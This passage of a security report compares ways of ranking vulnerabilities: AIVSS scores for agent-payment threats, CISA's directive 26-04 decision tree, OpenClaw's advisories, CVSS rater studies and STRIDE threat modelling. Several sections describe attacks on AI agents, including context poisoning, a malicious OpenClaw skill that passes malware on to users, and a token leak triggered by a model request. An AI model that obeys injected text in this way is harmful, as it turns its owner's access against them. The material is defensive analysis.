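(8.9 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.3.

With sub-agents, several of them can use the same authorisation at once. Aviv and colleagues raise the grade for interaction between agents from 0 to 1 and keep everything else the same, so the score becomes

(8.9 + 5.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.7.

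The architecture changed the score, but both scores are in the Medium band. The change might still have mattered, because another half grade on any factor would have raised the score to 7.0 and made the threat High.

Context poisoning has a CVSS score of 8.3, which is lower than replay's, but its factor sum of 6.5 is higher. Averaging each threat's two scores ranks context poisoning above replay in both architectures. CVSS alone ranks replay higher and rates both threats High.

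Huang had announced version 0.8 of AIVSS five months before the study appeared. Applying OWASP's new formula to the published CVSS scores and factor sums gives these results:

| Threat and architecture | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning | 8.3, High | 6.5 | 7.2, High | 9.4, Critical |
| Replay, single agents | 8.9, High | 4.0 | 6.3, Medium | 9.3, Critical |
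| Replay, sub-agents | 8.9, High | 5.0 | 6.7, Medium | 9.4, Critical |

For context poisoning, the calculation is 8.3 + 1.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 9.4. The last column is only an illustration, because version 0.8 replaces one of version 0.5's factors, goal-driven planning, with reliance on natural language. This difference doesn't affect the bands. If the other grades don't change, the three scores stay between 9.2 and 9.5 whatever grade the new factor receives. A full reassessment could change the other grades too, since OWASP added written definitions for each grade.

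The new formula also makes the architecture matter less for a flaw that is already severe. Giving replay a full grade for interaction between agents adds almost half a point under version 0.5 but only about a tenth of a point under version 0.8. A company using the new version would score replay almost the same whether an attacker can reuse a mandate only one use at a time or several agents can use it simultaneously.

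The change of version would have affected which threats Aviv and colleagues demonstrated, as well as the labels. They built demonstrations for the threats rated High, and replay wasn't one of them. Under version 0.8, without controls, every threat with a CVSS score of at least 7.0 is High or Critical, so replay would have qualified for a demonstration, perhaps along with many others.

Neither column gives the risk in a system with working defences. If a company had partial controls against all three cases, the version 0.8 scores would fall from Critical to High, at about 7.8, 7.7 and 7.8, but would still be almost identical. To decide which case to fix first, the company would have to examine its own system, for example whether the credential provider records which mandates have already been used.

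### Eight raters and one wide band

One person assigned the original scores, so Aviv and colleagues tested whether others would reach the same severity bands. They recruited eight raters from universities and industry and selected 25 threats, five from each of the five families in their catalogue. All eight rated the same five threats. Four of them also rated ten of the remaining threats, and the other four rated the other ten, for a total of 120 ratings.

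The raters first practised on two examples. For each threat, they then filled in the 11 CVSS base metrics and the ten AIVSS factors. The researchers calculated the scores from these entries, so the raters couldn't simply choose a plausible severity band.

The raters reproduced the original band in 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%), and pairs of raters agreed exactly 92.3% of the time. Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.984, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.963 to 1. The team had hoped for a lower bound of at least 0.61. But AC2 as they used it gives neighbouring bands most of the credit it gives an exact match. Krippendorff's alpha, which they used as a cross-check, was 0.802, with an interval from 0.520 to 0.978.

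These results suggest that people can apply the rubric consistently enough to agree on a band. They don't show that people agree on the individual grades, because very different grades can produce the same band. With a CVSS score of 8.0, any factor sum from 0.5 to 6.0 gives a Medium score under version 0.5, so two raters could disagree completely about five of the ten factors and still count as agreeing.

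The study also didn't test the effect of architecture. The questionnaire gave one architecture for each threat, the one in which the threat had the highest band, and the threats came from the existing catalogue. Respondents didn't have to decide whether a threat was possible with separate servers but not with a shared one, or find a connection on a diagram. Most of what the architectural analysis adds comes from those decisions, and two teams might make them differently.

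### A comparison with STRIDE-GPT

To find out whether another method would produce the same threats, Aviv and colleagues used STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. They ran it with GPT-5.3 once for each architecture. The descriptions they gave it covered the same roles, mandates and security properties, and differed only in the part about the architecture. They kept MAESTRO's terms and anything from their own list of threats out of these descriptions.

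The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios. Another model, GPT-5.5, compared each of the 48 catalogue threats with all 124 scenarios. It counted a match as full if the scenarios covered the component, the failure, the harm and the relevant architecture, and as partial if they covered the main failure and harm but missed a detail specific to AP2. The researchers reviewed the 32 matches it proposed and changed one from full to partial.

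| Family, by what the attack corrupts | Threats | High | Full match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The context in which agents form or carry out mandates | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Signing authority | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Trust in software and other parties | 13 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The state of the transaction | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Records of who was responsible | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
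| Total | 48 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 16 |

STRIDE-GPT therefore fully or partly identified two thirds of the threats in the catalogue, and its scenarios revealed no new ones. It did worst on threats involving records of responsibility, which is surprising because repudiation is one of STRIDE's six threat types.

Two outside security specialists then examined the 16 threats with no match. After resolving one disagreement, they judged all 16 to be valid and different from the threats STRIDE-GPT had found. This supports the claim that the catalogue contains threats that the five runs did not produce. Some matches may still have been missed, because the researchers checked the matches the model reported against the scenarios, but not the cases where it reported none. The specialists could not fill this gap, since they received the catalogue and the AP2 documents but not the 124 scenarios. The true overlap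 may therefore be somewhat larger than two thirds.

The comparison also can't show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE, because a research team that had studied the protocol closely applied MAESTRO, while a program applied STRIDE, running once for each of the five architectures. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that a single run per architecture can't show how much the program's output varies. A person with the research team's knowledge and time might have found many of the missing threats using STRIDE. A quick automated analysis can be a useful start, but a team that stopped there would have missed 16 of these 48 threats, or slightly fewer.

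### A scanner on a system built for testing

Aviv and colleagues also turned the catalogue into a scanner that uses architecture to select relevant threats and severity to limit which ones it tests by attack. It first identifies a system's roles, agents and tool connections, then discards threats that can't arise in that architecture. One layer checks the code and configuration against fixed rules. Another uses a language model to look for differences between what one role signs and what another verifies or carries out. A third attacks a temporary copy of the system. Because these attacks are resource-intensive, it tries only the eight threats with the highest AIVSS scores, and only if they score at least 4.0.

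The researchers tested the scanner on four of the five architectures, leaving out single agents, and ran each configuration five times. With all three layers, the scanner found the following.

| Architecture | Threats present | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tool servers | 5 | 4 | Malicious tool descriptions |
| Sub-agents | 5 | 3 | Context poisoning, and sub-agents whose individually valid actions exceed the user's intent |
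| Marketplace | 2 | 1 | Gradual weakening of an agent's instructions |
| Shared tool server | 6 | 6 | None |

It found 14 of the 18 cases. The fixed rules alone found ten, so most of the successes didn't require a language model. But each layer found at least one threat that the other two missed. For example, only the live attacks revealed tool calls made before the user had consented.

Context poisoning shows how much detection depends on the architecture. With a shared tool server, both the fixed rules and the comparison between roles found it in every run. In the marketplace, only the comparison did. With sub-agents, all three layers missed it every time, although it is one of the eight High threats. A clean scanner report would therefore mean less for a company with sub-agents than for one with a shared server.

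The results measure how many known threats the scanner found, but not how many false alarms it raised. The same team wrote the catalogue, designed the scanner and built the test systems, because no complete public AP2 system existed at the time. The scanner will probably do worse on code by people who have never seen its list of threats.

The demonstrations have the same limit, because they show what can happen when developers make certain mistakes but not how often developers will make them. The protocol downgrade works if a shopping agent accepts an address that differs from the real one by a single character. The theft of another merchant's credentials works if the credential provider doesn't record which merchant each credential belongs to.

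The attack on risk data has stronger support. Aviv and colleagues report that in Google's reference code, the shopping agent writes the risk data and can change them, and nobody verifies where they came from. Someone with a stolen card could run their own agent, report a low risk, and claim to have passed the extra identity check. The researchers didn't test whether a bank or card network would catch the payment afterwards.

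According to Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, work on the standard will continue in two groups at FIDO, an industry association that develops login standards. Before many shops depend on the protocol, those groups could still require signed risk data. Each company will still decide whether a tool server is shared or separate, unless the standard begins to cover deployment.

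## Ranking by exposure: CISA's directive 26-04 and the OpenClaw flaws

Where a company installs an agent can matter as much as how it builds one. A flaw that is urgent on a server facing the Internet may be able to wait on a laptop behind a firewall. On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made this difference part of a Binding Operational Directive (BOD), a compulsory order to federal agencies. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline for fixing a vulnerability depends on four questions:

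- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE number, the identifier used in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An agency therefore only has to work out whether its own system is exposed.

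The directive covers civilian executive branch agencies, but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies have 180 days to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

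### From severity bands to known attacks

CISA and its predecessor had set federal deadlines in three earlier ways.

| Directive | What determined the deadline | Deadline | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-01 (2015) | Critical severity | 30 days | Internet-facing |
| 19-02 (2019) | CVSS severity band | Critical 15 days, High 30 days | Internet-accessible |
| 22-01 (2021) | Inclusion in the KEV catalogue | Two weeks, or six months for CVE numbers assigned before 2021 | All |
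| 26-04 (2026) | The four questions | From three days to the next major upgrade | All |

Before 2026, exposure determined only whether a flaw had a federal deadline. Under CISA's *BOD 19-02*, agencies had 15 days to fix a critical flaw on a public website, but no federal deadline for the same flaw inside their networks. The directive then ranked the exposed flaws by severity. CISA later acknowledged that the CVSS base score alone is "insufficient to drive prioritization".

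One problem was that too many flaws were rated severe. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), 56% of the vulnerabilities identified in 2020 (10,342 of 18,358) were High or Critical. In *BOD 22-01*, CISA estimated that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, and it created the KEV catalogue so that agencies could fix those first. CISA also noted that some of the most damaging attacks had combined flaws rated High, Medium or Low, which a team working down from Critical might not have reached.

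Under the KEV deadlines, an agency had the same two weeks to fix a listed flaw whether it was on a public website or an isolated workstation. Directive 26-04 revokes both earlier rules and considers both exposure and exploitation.

CISA expects the change to save work and speed up urgent repairs. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But three days is a very short time. A Verizon report cited by CISA officials found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, and that the median time for a full fix was 43 days. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Agencies already face similar deadlines. On a Tuesday in October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported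 one in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

### A server flaw in the decision tree

The four questions form a decision tree like those used in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers them one at a time, following the branch for each answer until reaching an action. SSVC doesn't weight or add up the answers, so nobody has to decide how many points total control is worth. The answers can still be too coarse, and the tree's designer has to choose an action for every combination. Jonathan Spring, who criticised the CVSS formula in 2018, helped to create SSVC and is now a senior technical adviser at CISA.

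CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published the directive as an SSVC tree. Its *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives an outcome for each of the 16 possible combinations.

| Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Not in KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | In KEV, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
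| No | Partial | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

Consider again the flaw that lets an attacker run code on the company assistant's web server. Assume that nobody has exploited it yet and that an attacker could automate the attack.

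```
In the KEV catalogue?       no
  Publicly exposed?         no
    Automatable?            yes
      Control?              total  -->  60 days
```

If the company opened the server to the Internet, the deadline would fall to three days. If CISA then added the flaw to the KEV catalogue, the company would also have to check whether someone had already broken in, because a patch doesn't normally remove an attacker. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the Internet can change the required timeline, so a team that can't patch quickly could get a longer deadline that way.

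Exposure changes the outcome in six of the eight combinations of the other answers. KEV status changes it in all eight, although in one case it only adds the forensic check. If attackers are known to exploit a flaw, can automate the attack and can use it to gain total control, the deadline is three days even on a system that isn't publicly exposed.

The tree also ranks the cafeteria screens and the payroll database better than CVSS did. The menu flaw gives attackers total control of an isolated system, so its deadline is 60 days if they can automate the attack and the next upgrade if they can't. The payroll flaw gives them partial control of a system that outsiders can reach, so its deadline is 14 days if they can automate the attack and 60 days if they can't. The payroll flaw therefore comes first, except that the two tie if only the menu flaw can be automated.

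But this result depends on the menu screens being isolated. CISA's question about control concerns the software, not the harm to the organisation. If the cafeteria moved its menu to a public website with the same automatable flaw, the flaw would have to be fixed within three days, and the menu would rank above payroll. Other SSVC trees include questions about safety and the organisation's mission. The directive has no such question, so it covers exposure but leaves out most of what impact means in a threat model.

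### EPSS and the chance of an attack

The KEV catalogue records attacks that have already happened. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance of an attack in the next 30 days, such as 7.2% for EchoLeak, and its estimates change as new evidence appears. CISA's four questions don't include EPSS, but Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports that Thorsten Rosendahl of the security group Cisco Talos thinks organisations should also consider it.

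EPSS and severity can rank two flaws in opposite orders. Suppose one flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS estimate of 0.1%, while another has a score of 6.5 and an estimate of 30%. An attack on the first would do more damage to the software, but an attack on the second is 300 times as likely.

If the estimates are accurate, attackers will exploit about three in ten flaws with an estimate of 30% somewhere during the month. A particular company's risk of a break-in may differ from 30%, from almost none if the flaw is on an isolated machine to a great deal if the company has a thousand exposed copies.

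EPSS could be most useful before a flaw enters the KEV catalogue. *KEVology*, by the security company runZero, found that widely available exploit tools often appear days, weeks or even years before CISA lists the flaw. It also found that only 32% of listed flaws let an attacker gain initial access immediately. The rest can still be dangerous later in an attack, but a team defending its perimeter might reasonably treat them differently.

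### OpenClaw's flaws by component

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers or servers. It takes instructions through chat services such as Telegram and Slack, and can run commands, edit files and control a browser. It was first released in November 2025 and renamed OpenClaw in January 2026. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 security advisories published between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day.

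*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 advisories up to 15 April by component.

| Component | Role | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects and authenticates the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel inputs | Receive messages from chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands the agent may run | 77 | 16.4% |
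| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Isolates the agent's work from the computer | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add instructions and abilities | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Computer, model provider, links between agents | Other interfaces | 6 | 1.3% |

Seven of the gateway advisories are Critical and 47 are High, together 45% of the component's total. For the container boundary, two are Critical and 14 are High, together 41%. The severity profiles are similar, but attackers reach the two components in very different ways. The gateway accepts network connections, while an attacker usually has to influence the agent or its configuration before attacking the container. An owner who knows this can start with the gateway if it is exposed.

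The number of advisories is a weaker guide to risk. The command policy had the largest share in February, at 24%, but this fell to 16% by April as researchers reported more flaws elsewhere. The context window has only 11 advisories, but text there can make the model request harmful actions that the command policy treats as legitimate.

Sorting by component also reveals shared causes. In 13 of the early channel advisories, developers had identified permitted senders by names that people can change instead of by permanent account numbers. A severity list shows these as 13 separate problems, but Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented them all.

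In another case, three flaws, each rated Moderate or High, combine into a complete takeover. The first lets a caller redirect the gateway client to any address. The second lets a request from the model do the same, which sends the gateway's access token to the attacker. With that token, the attacker can use the third flaw to change the list of approved commands and run code on the computer. The tree in directive 26-04 doesn't account for such combinations, because analysts answer its questions for one flaw at a time. The first two flaws could look like partial losses of control and get longer deadlines than the takeover they make possible.

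### A laptop and an exposed server

One flaw in OpenClaw's sandbox left its remote-screen service without a password. Anyone who could reach it over a network could see and control the sandbox. If an analyst rates the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability all High, the CVSS 3.1 base score is 9.8. Suppose one installation accepts connections only from the laptop it runs on and another is open to the Internet. Also assume that attackers can automate the attack, that it gives them total control and that the flaw isn't in the KEV catalogue.

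| Method | Laptop only | Open to the Internet |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| CVSS adjusted for local access | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Deadline under the 2019 directive | None | 15 days |
| Deadline under directive 26-04 | 60 days | 3 days |

The adjusted CVSS score correctly puts the exposed server first, but the laptop still looks severe. Directive 26-04 gives the laptop's owner 20 times as long to fix the flaw as the server's owner. That difference assumes the flaw gives an attacker total control. An analyst who thinks controlling the sandbox falls short of controlling OpenClaw would answer "partial", and the exposed server's deadline would become 14 days. If attackers began exploiting the flaw and CISA listed it, an answer of "total" would give both machines a three-day deadline.

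*ASTELD* (2026) relays reports that more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations are set up in the riskier way, facing the Internet. Over 30,000 had material security risks, and over 15,000 were directly exploitable through known ways of running code remotely. These figures come from outside trackers, which may count installations differently. If they are roughly right, only about 3% of the exposed installations were exploitable in this way, so an owner needs to know the installed version and its flaws as well as its exposure.

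### Exposed to messages instead of connections

A laptop with no open ports can still receive an attacker's instructions, because an agent's chat adapter can fetch messages from the chat service without the attacker connecting to the laptop. Before a fix, OpenClaw's Telegram adapter let an owner identify a permitted sender by username. If a trusted friend gave up the name "@alice", a stranger could claim it and send commands that the agent would accept.

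CERT/CC defines a publicly exposed system as one that untrusted parties can access through public networks. That could include an agent that receives strangers' messages, but agencies probably won't read the definition so broadly. According to Inside Privacy, they have to identify and tag systems that outsiders can reach at a routable IP address, and the laptop doesn't have one.

The repair deadline depends on whether messages count as exposure. Suppose the username flaw isn't in the KEV catalogue, gives the sender total control, and can't be automated reliably because attackers have to find out which names an owner permits. If messages count as exposure, the deadline is 14 days. If they don't, and the laptop therefore isn't considered exposed, the repair can wait for the next upgrade.

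CISA concentrates on network exposure because attackers inside a network often use valid credentials and exploitable configurations instead of software flaws, according to its explanation quoted by Help Net Security. To counter these attackers, it recommends measures such as network segmentation and stronger logins. This makes sense for an ordinary internal server, but an agent already has credentials and may have permission to cross the network, so an injected instruction can be enough to get past these measures.

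Judging the exposure of each component would be better than treating every agent that reads outside content as publicly exposed, which would be simpler but would also shorten the deadlines for flaws that no message can trigger. A flaw in a screen-sharing port is exposed if strangers can connect to the port, and a flaw in a tool is exposed if strangers' text can make the model call it. The agency would need a data-flow diagram to tell which flaws are exposed, and it could no longer give the whole machine a single tag.

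Even this rule would leave out weaknesses without a CVE number. CISA requires a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy before it lists a flaw in the KEV catalogue. EchoLeak had a CVE number because it was a specific flaw in Copilot. The model's general inability to separate instructions from data has no CVE number of its own and no patch, so no deadline applies to it.

Researchers can sometimes identify part of the general weakness as a specific flaw. Four early OpenClaw advisories concern particular routes by which outside text entered the model's context, such as a Slack channel's description or an error log's headers. Developers can fix each of these routes, but they can't do the same for email that an assistant has to read. The lethal trifecta is more useful for assessing that risk because it considers the agent's abilities in combination.

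One malicious OpenClaw skill claimed to provide financial data and told users to install an extra program, which was malware. OpenClaw placed the skill's text in the model's context with the same authority as its owner's instructions, and the agent could pass the request on to the user. The attacker needed no coding error in the command policy because the user ran the program. An owner would have to remove the skill and restrict where new ones come from, but neither a severity score nor the four questions would put those tasks on the list.

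### The case for scoring first

Severity scores have one large practical advantage over an exposure ranking. An analyst can score a flaw when it becomes public, without knowing anything about the software's users. In 2019, CISA gave a similar reason for using severity bands, saying that it couldn't know each agency's particular risks and controls.

In BOD 22-01, CISA reported that, among vulnerabilities with known exploitation, attackers were using 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. An organisation that waits for a KEV listing may not act until someone else has been attacked. A high score at disclosure gives the organisation a reason to look for the affected software immediately, although most high-scoring flaws will never be exploited.

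Directive 26-04 still depends partly on general severity. It considers whether an attacker can automate an attack and how much control the attack gives. Both are properties of the flaw, and CISA assesses them centrally. That saves each agency from repeating the analysis, but the law firm Wiley warns that the information may be incomplete or hard to verify. Wiley also points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws without a patch.

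Scores also help when nobody has an inventory. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes incidents in which an attacker with a stolen access token could control an installation and run code on its host. A student or office worker who installed OpenClaw may not know whether its management port is open, but can understand a Critical warning and install an update. One update often fixes many flaws, so this person gains little from ranking them separately.

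A large agency can use both methods by setting deadlines with the tree and then ordering the flaws within each deadline by severity or EPSS. This would be especially helpful for the 60% that can wait until the next upgrade, because the tree gives them all the same priority.

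## How consistently people apply each method, and at what cost

CISA answers three of the directive's four questions itself, so every agency works from the same answers. Most organisations that score flaws or diagram systems have nobody to settle disagreements this way. Their rankings depend partly on who does the work and how much time they have.

### Rating the same flaw twice

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* surveyed 196 CVSS users about how their workplaces use the scores and also tested how consistently they score flaws. Wunder and colleagues randomly split the respondents into two groups, and each person scored four flaws under version 3.1. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced analysts had said often cause disagreement, and took the correct values from FIRST's guidance and worked examples.

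| Metric | Flaw | Correct value | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Chrome runs malicious code from a web page | Network | About 70% |
| Attack Vector | Adobe Acrobat opens a malformed file | Local | About 60% |
| Attack Vector | An attacker intercepts a connection | Network | About 60% |
| User Interaction | A victim clicks a link that runs an attacker's code | Required | 76% |
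| User Interaction | A victim visits a page that contains an attacker's code | Required | 58% |
| Scope | The two web-page flaws above | Changed | About 40% |
| Scope | Chrome, Acrobat and an SQL injection | Unchanged | About 60% |

About 60% of respondents chose "Unchanged" for each of the five flaws in the Scope comparison, whether or not that was correct. One respondent wrote of this metric, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

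How an analyst scores User Interaction and Scope can change the severity band. Suppose an attacker can plant code on a web page without logging in, and the code causes low losses of confidentiality and integrity when someone visits. With FIRST's values for the two metrics, the score is 6.1, which is Medium. An analyst who thinks visiting a page isn't user interaction gets 7.2, which is High. One who sets Scope to Unchanged gets 5.4. Microsoft and NVD also disagreed about Scope when they scored EchoLeak.

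Nine months later, 59 of the respondents scored two of their flaws again, along with two that were new to them, and 68% of them put at least one repeated flaw in a different severity band than before. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed band, 27 upwards and 24 downwards, so the respondents hadn't just become stricter. If everyone were equally likely to change a rating, about 68% of people would be expected to change at least one, which suggests that the result isn't due to a few careless people.

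Years of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. Respondents who used FIRST's documentation while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% had never read it. Personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy, and Wunder and colleagues mainly blame the metrics and their documentation. FIRST removed the Scope metric in version 4.0, but analysts still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends, and they may disagree about that too.

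The survey probably overstates the disagreement in ordinary CVSS work. The researchers deliberately chose contentious metrics, and respondents scored alone, whereas 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores at work. But agreement on a score can also be misleading. One respondent chose a physical attack vector only to get the Low score they thought the finding deserved. The eight people who scored threats to agent payments with AIVSS agreed much more often, but that study measured agreement only on severity bands.

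Scoring is at least quick. The median respondent spends five minutes on a flaw, so scoring 100 flaws takes a little over eight hours. Having a second person score them all independently would double that.

### What student teams found with STRIDE

Detailed figures for architecture-based threat modelling come from a university course. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) followed 57 master's students in computer science who applied STRIDE to a newspaper's publishing system. After three lectures, the students worked in teams of about four, with about 50 pages of documentation. They drew a data-flow diagram, went through Microsoft's catalogue of threats for each type of element, and wrote up the threats they found. The researchers then judged each threat and counted the ones each team had missed.

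In the first two years, the system had no security controls. In the third year, the teams first added authentication and authorisation, and their diagrams were more than three times as large.

| Average per team | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Hours of work, all members together | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats per hour, without the write-up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
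| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |

Writing up the threats took about half the time in the first two years. Counting that time, a team produced only 0.9 correct threats per hour.

Results varied widely between teams. One of the first ten teams found 53 correct threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Without the best team, the average share of threats found falls from 36% to 29%. Teams that spent longer didn't find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

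The researchers measured how much of a catalogue of threats the teams found, so missing two thirds of it is less alarming than it sounds. A team could miss several unlikely ways of overloading a server and still find the threat that would ruin the newspaper. The researchers also counted a threat as correct only if it matched a catalogue entry, so they would have marked a serious threat missing from the catalogue as a mistake.

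The counts also leave out a benefit. Before the analysis, all four third-year teams had assumed that some form of authentication existed. Afterwards they specified hard-to-guess credentials, encrypted logins and sessions that expire. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation, but teams can't get this kind of improvement from a list of known flaws, because unwritten requirements have no score.

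Students using STRIDE took 33 minutes on average to find a correct threat, compared with five minutes for a CVSS score, but these times cover different tasks. The students only listed threats and didn't rank them, while a CVSS analyst starts with a flaw that somebody else has found. Aim's researchers spent about three months on Copilot before anyone could score EchoLeak.

### Considering risk during the search

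Engineers usually rank threats after listing them, but they can also consider risk while they search. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared the two procedures in industry. Participants who considered risk while searching found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether each attack was feasible. Those who ranked threats afterwards found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

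In an article with nearly the same title, Tuma and colleagues report on two industrial cases in which both procedures produced the same number of threats in a given time and security expertise had only a small effect. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but if the result holds elsewhere, a team could miss many threats in the catalogue and still have a good list of priorities.

Teams also shorten the work by assuming that some threats don't apply. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined 640 assumptions in 96 STRIDE models of the same system and found that people mostly used them to exclude threats from further analysis. An engineer who assumes that suppliers' files are harmless excludes the poisoned invoice before anyone grades its exposure or impact. Two teams could therefore draw the same diagram, use the same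 scales and still produce different rankings. CVSS makes some disagreements easier to find, because the analyst must give every base metric a value and usually publishes those values with the score.

Companies are doing more architectural threat and risk analysis despite its cost. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) cites data from 128 organisations that show an increase of more than 65%. How well companies do this analysis is less clear. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024) that few studies examine how organisations apply threat modelling in practice.

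### ThreatFinderAI and the expert threat model

An AI system adds another cost, because the team needs to know about attacks on models as well as ordinary software. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built an open-source tool, ThreatFinderAI, that supplies some of this knowledge. Its procedure has seven steps:

1. The user names the main asset and the property to protect, such as customer data and confidentiality.
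2. The user draws the system with a set of symbols for AI components.
3. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing.
4. It looks up threats to those assets in MITRE ATLAS and in catalogues from OWASP and the EU's cybersecurity agency.
5. The user decides which of the suggested threats apply.
6. The tool suggests controls.
7. The user estimates how often the remaining risks will occur and what they will cost, and the tool simulates the losses.

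To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts first listed by hand 44 threats to a platform for sharing and analysing clinical data. Seven people with no stated cybersecurity knowledge then used the tool on the same architecture. The experts judged that four of the seven (two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist) had found all the relevant threats. Von der Assen and colleagues conclude that the participants "effectively identified all potential threats", which overstates this result.

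The test was also easier than it looks, because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list. A user who accepted every suggestion would have found all 44, along with 52 others. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats users kept, and the experiment had no comparison group without the tool. The experiment suggests that a good catalogue can help people without security training recognise known threats, but it can't show whether they would notice a threat missing from the catalogue.

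### Simulating the losses

In the seventh step, the user gives low and high estimates for the cost of one event and for the number of events, along with a level of confidence in each range. The tool fits a log-normal distribution to the costs, which allows for a few very expensive events, and a Poisson distribution to the number of events. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing at random from both distributions 100,000 times to estimate the range of outcomes.

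Suppose the company with the assistant expects a supplier to steal data through it once in five years on average. The company is 90% confident that one theft would cost between $20,000 and $500,000. The median cost is the square root of the product of these limits:

√(20,000 × 500,000) = $100,000.

The possibility of very expensive thefts raises the mean cost per theft to about $161,000. The chance of a year without a theft is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, so a simulation of 100,000 years would give about 82,000 years with no loss. The average loss is 0.2 × $161,000, or about $32,000 a year. In about 1% of years, the company would lose more than $500,000.

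ThreatFinderAI summarises such results with the losses at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. In this example all three are zero, because more than 80% of the years have no theft. The tool also plots the chance of exceeding each level of loss, which would show the danger, but a manager who compared only the three percentiles would rank this threat last.

Von der Assen and colleagues applied the simulation to a law firm that was considering a language model for drafting objection letters. They reported an expected annual loss of 1.8 million Swiss francs from departing customers. But the upper estimates were five such losses in ten years at 500,000 francs each, or 2.5 million in total, so the 1.8 million makes sense only as a ten-year figure. Even then it looks high, since 2.5 losses at 300,000 francs each would come to 750,000.

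The simulation can show how uncertain an estimate is, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. If the company guessed two thefts in five years instead of one, the estimated average annual loss would double. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on AI risks to prove such estimates correct.

### Automating the scores

Language models could further reduce the work of scoring. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 catalogued flaws and asked them for the eight CVSS 3.1 base metrics. GPT-5 did best, matching the published value 79% of the time. Always choosing the most common value for each metric would have been right 57% of the time.

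| Metric | GPT-5 | Always choosing the commonest value |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Attack Vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack Complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Privileges Required | 72% | 50% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

The 79% is GPT-5's average accuracy on a single metric, but a score depends on all eight. If its mistakes were independent across metrics, GPT-5 would get all eight right for about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher because mistakes tend to occur together, but it must be well below 79%.

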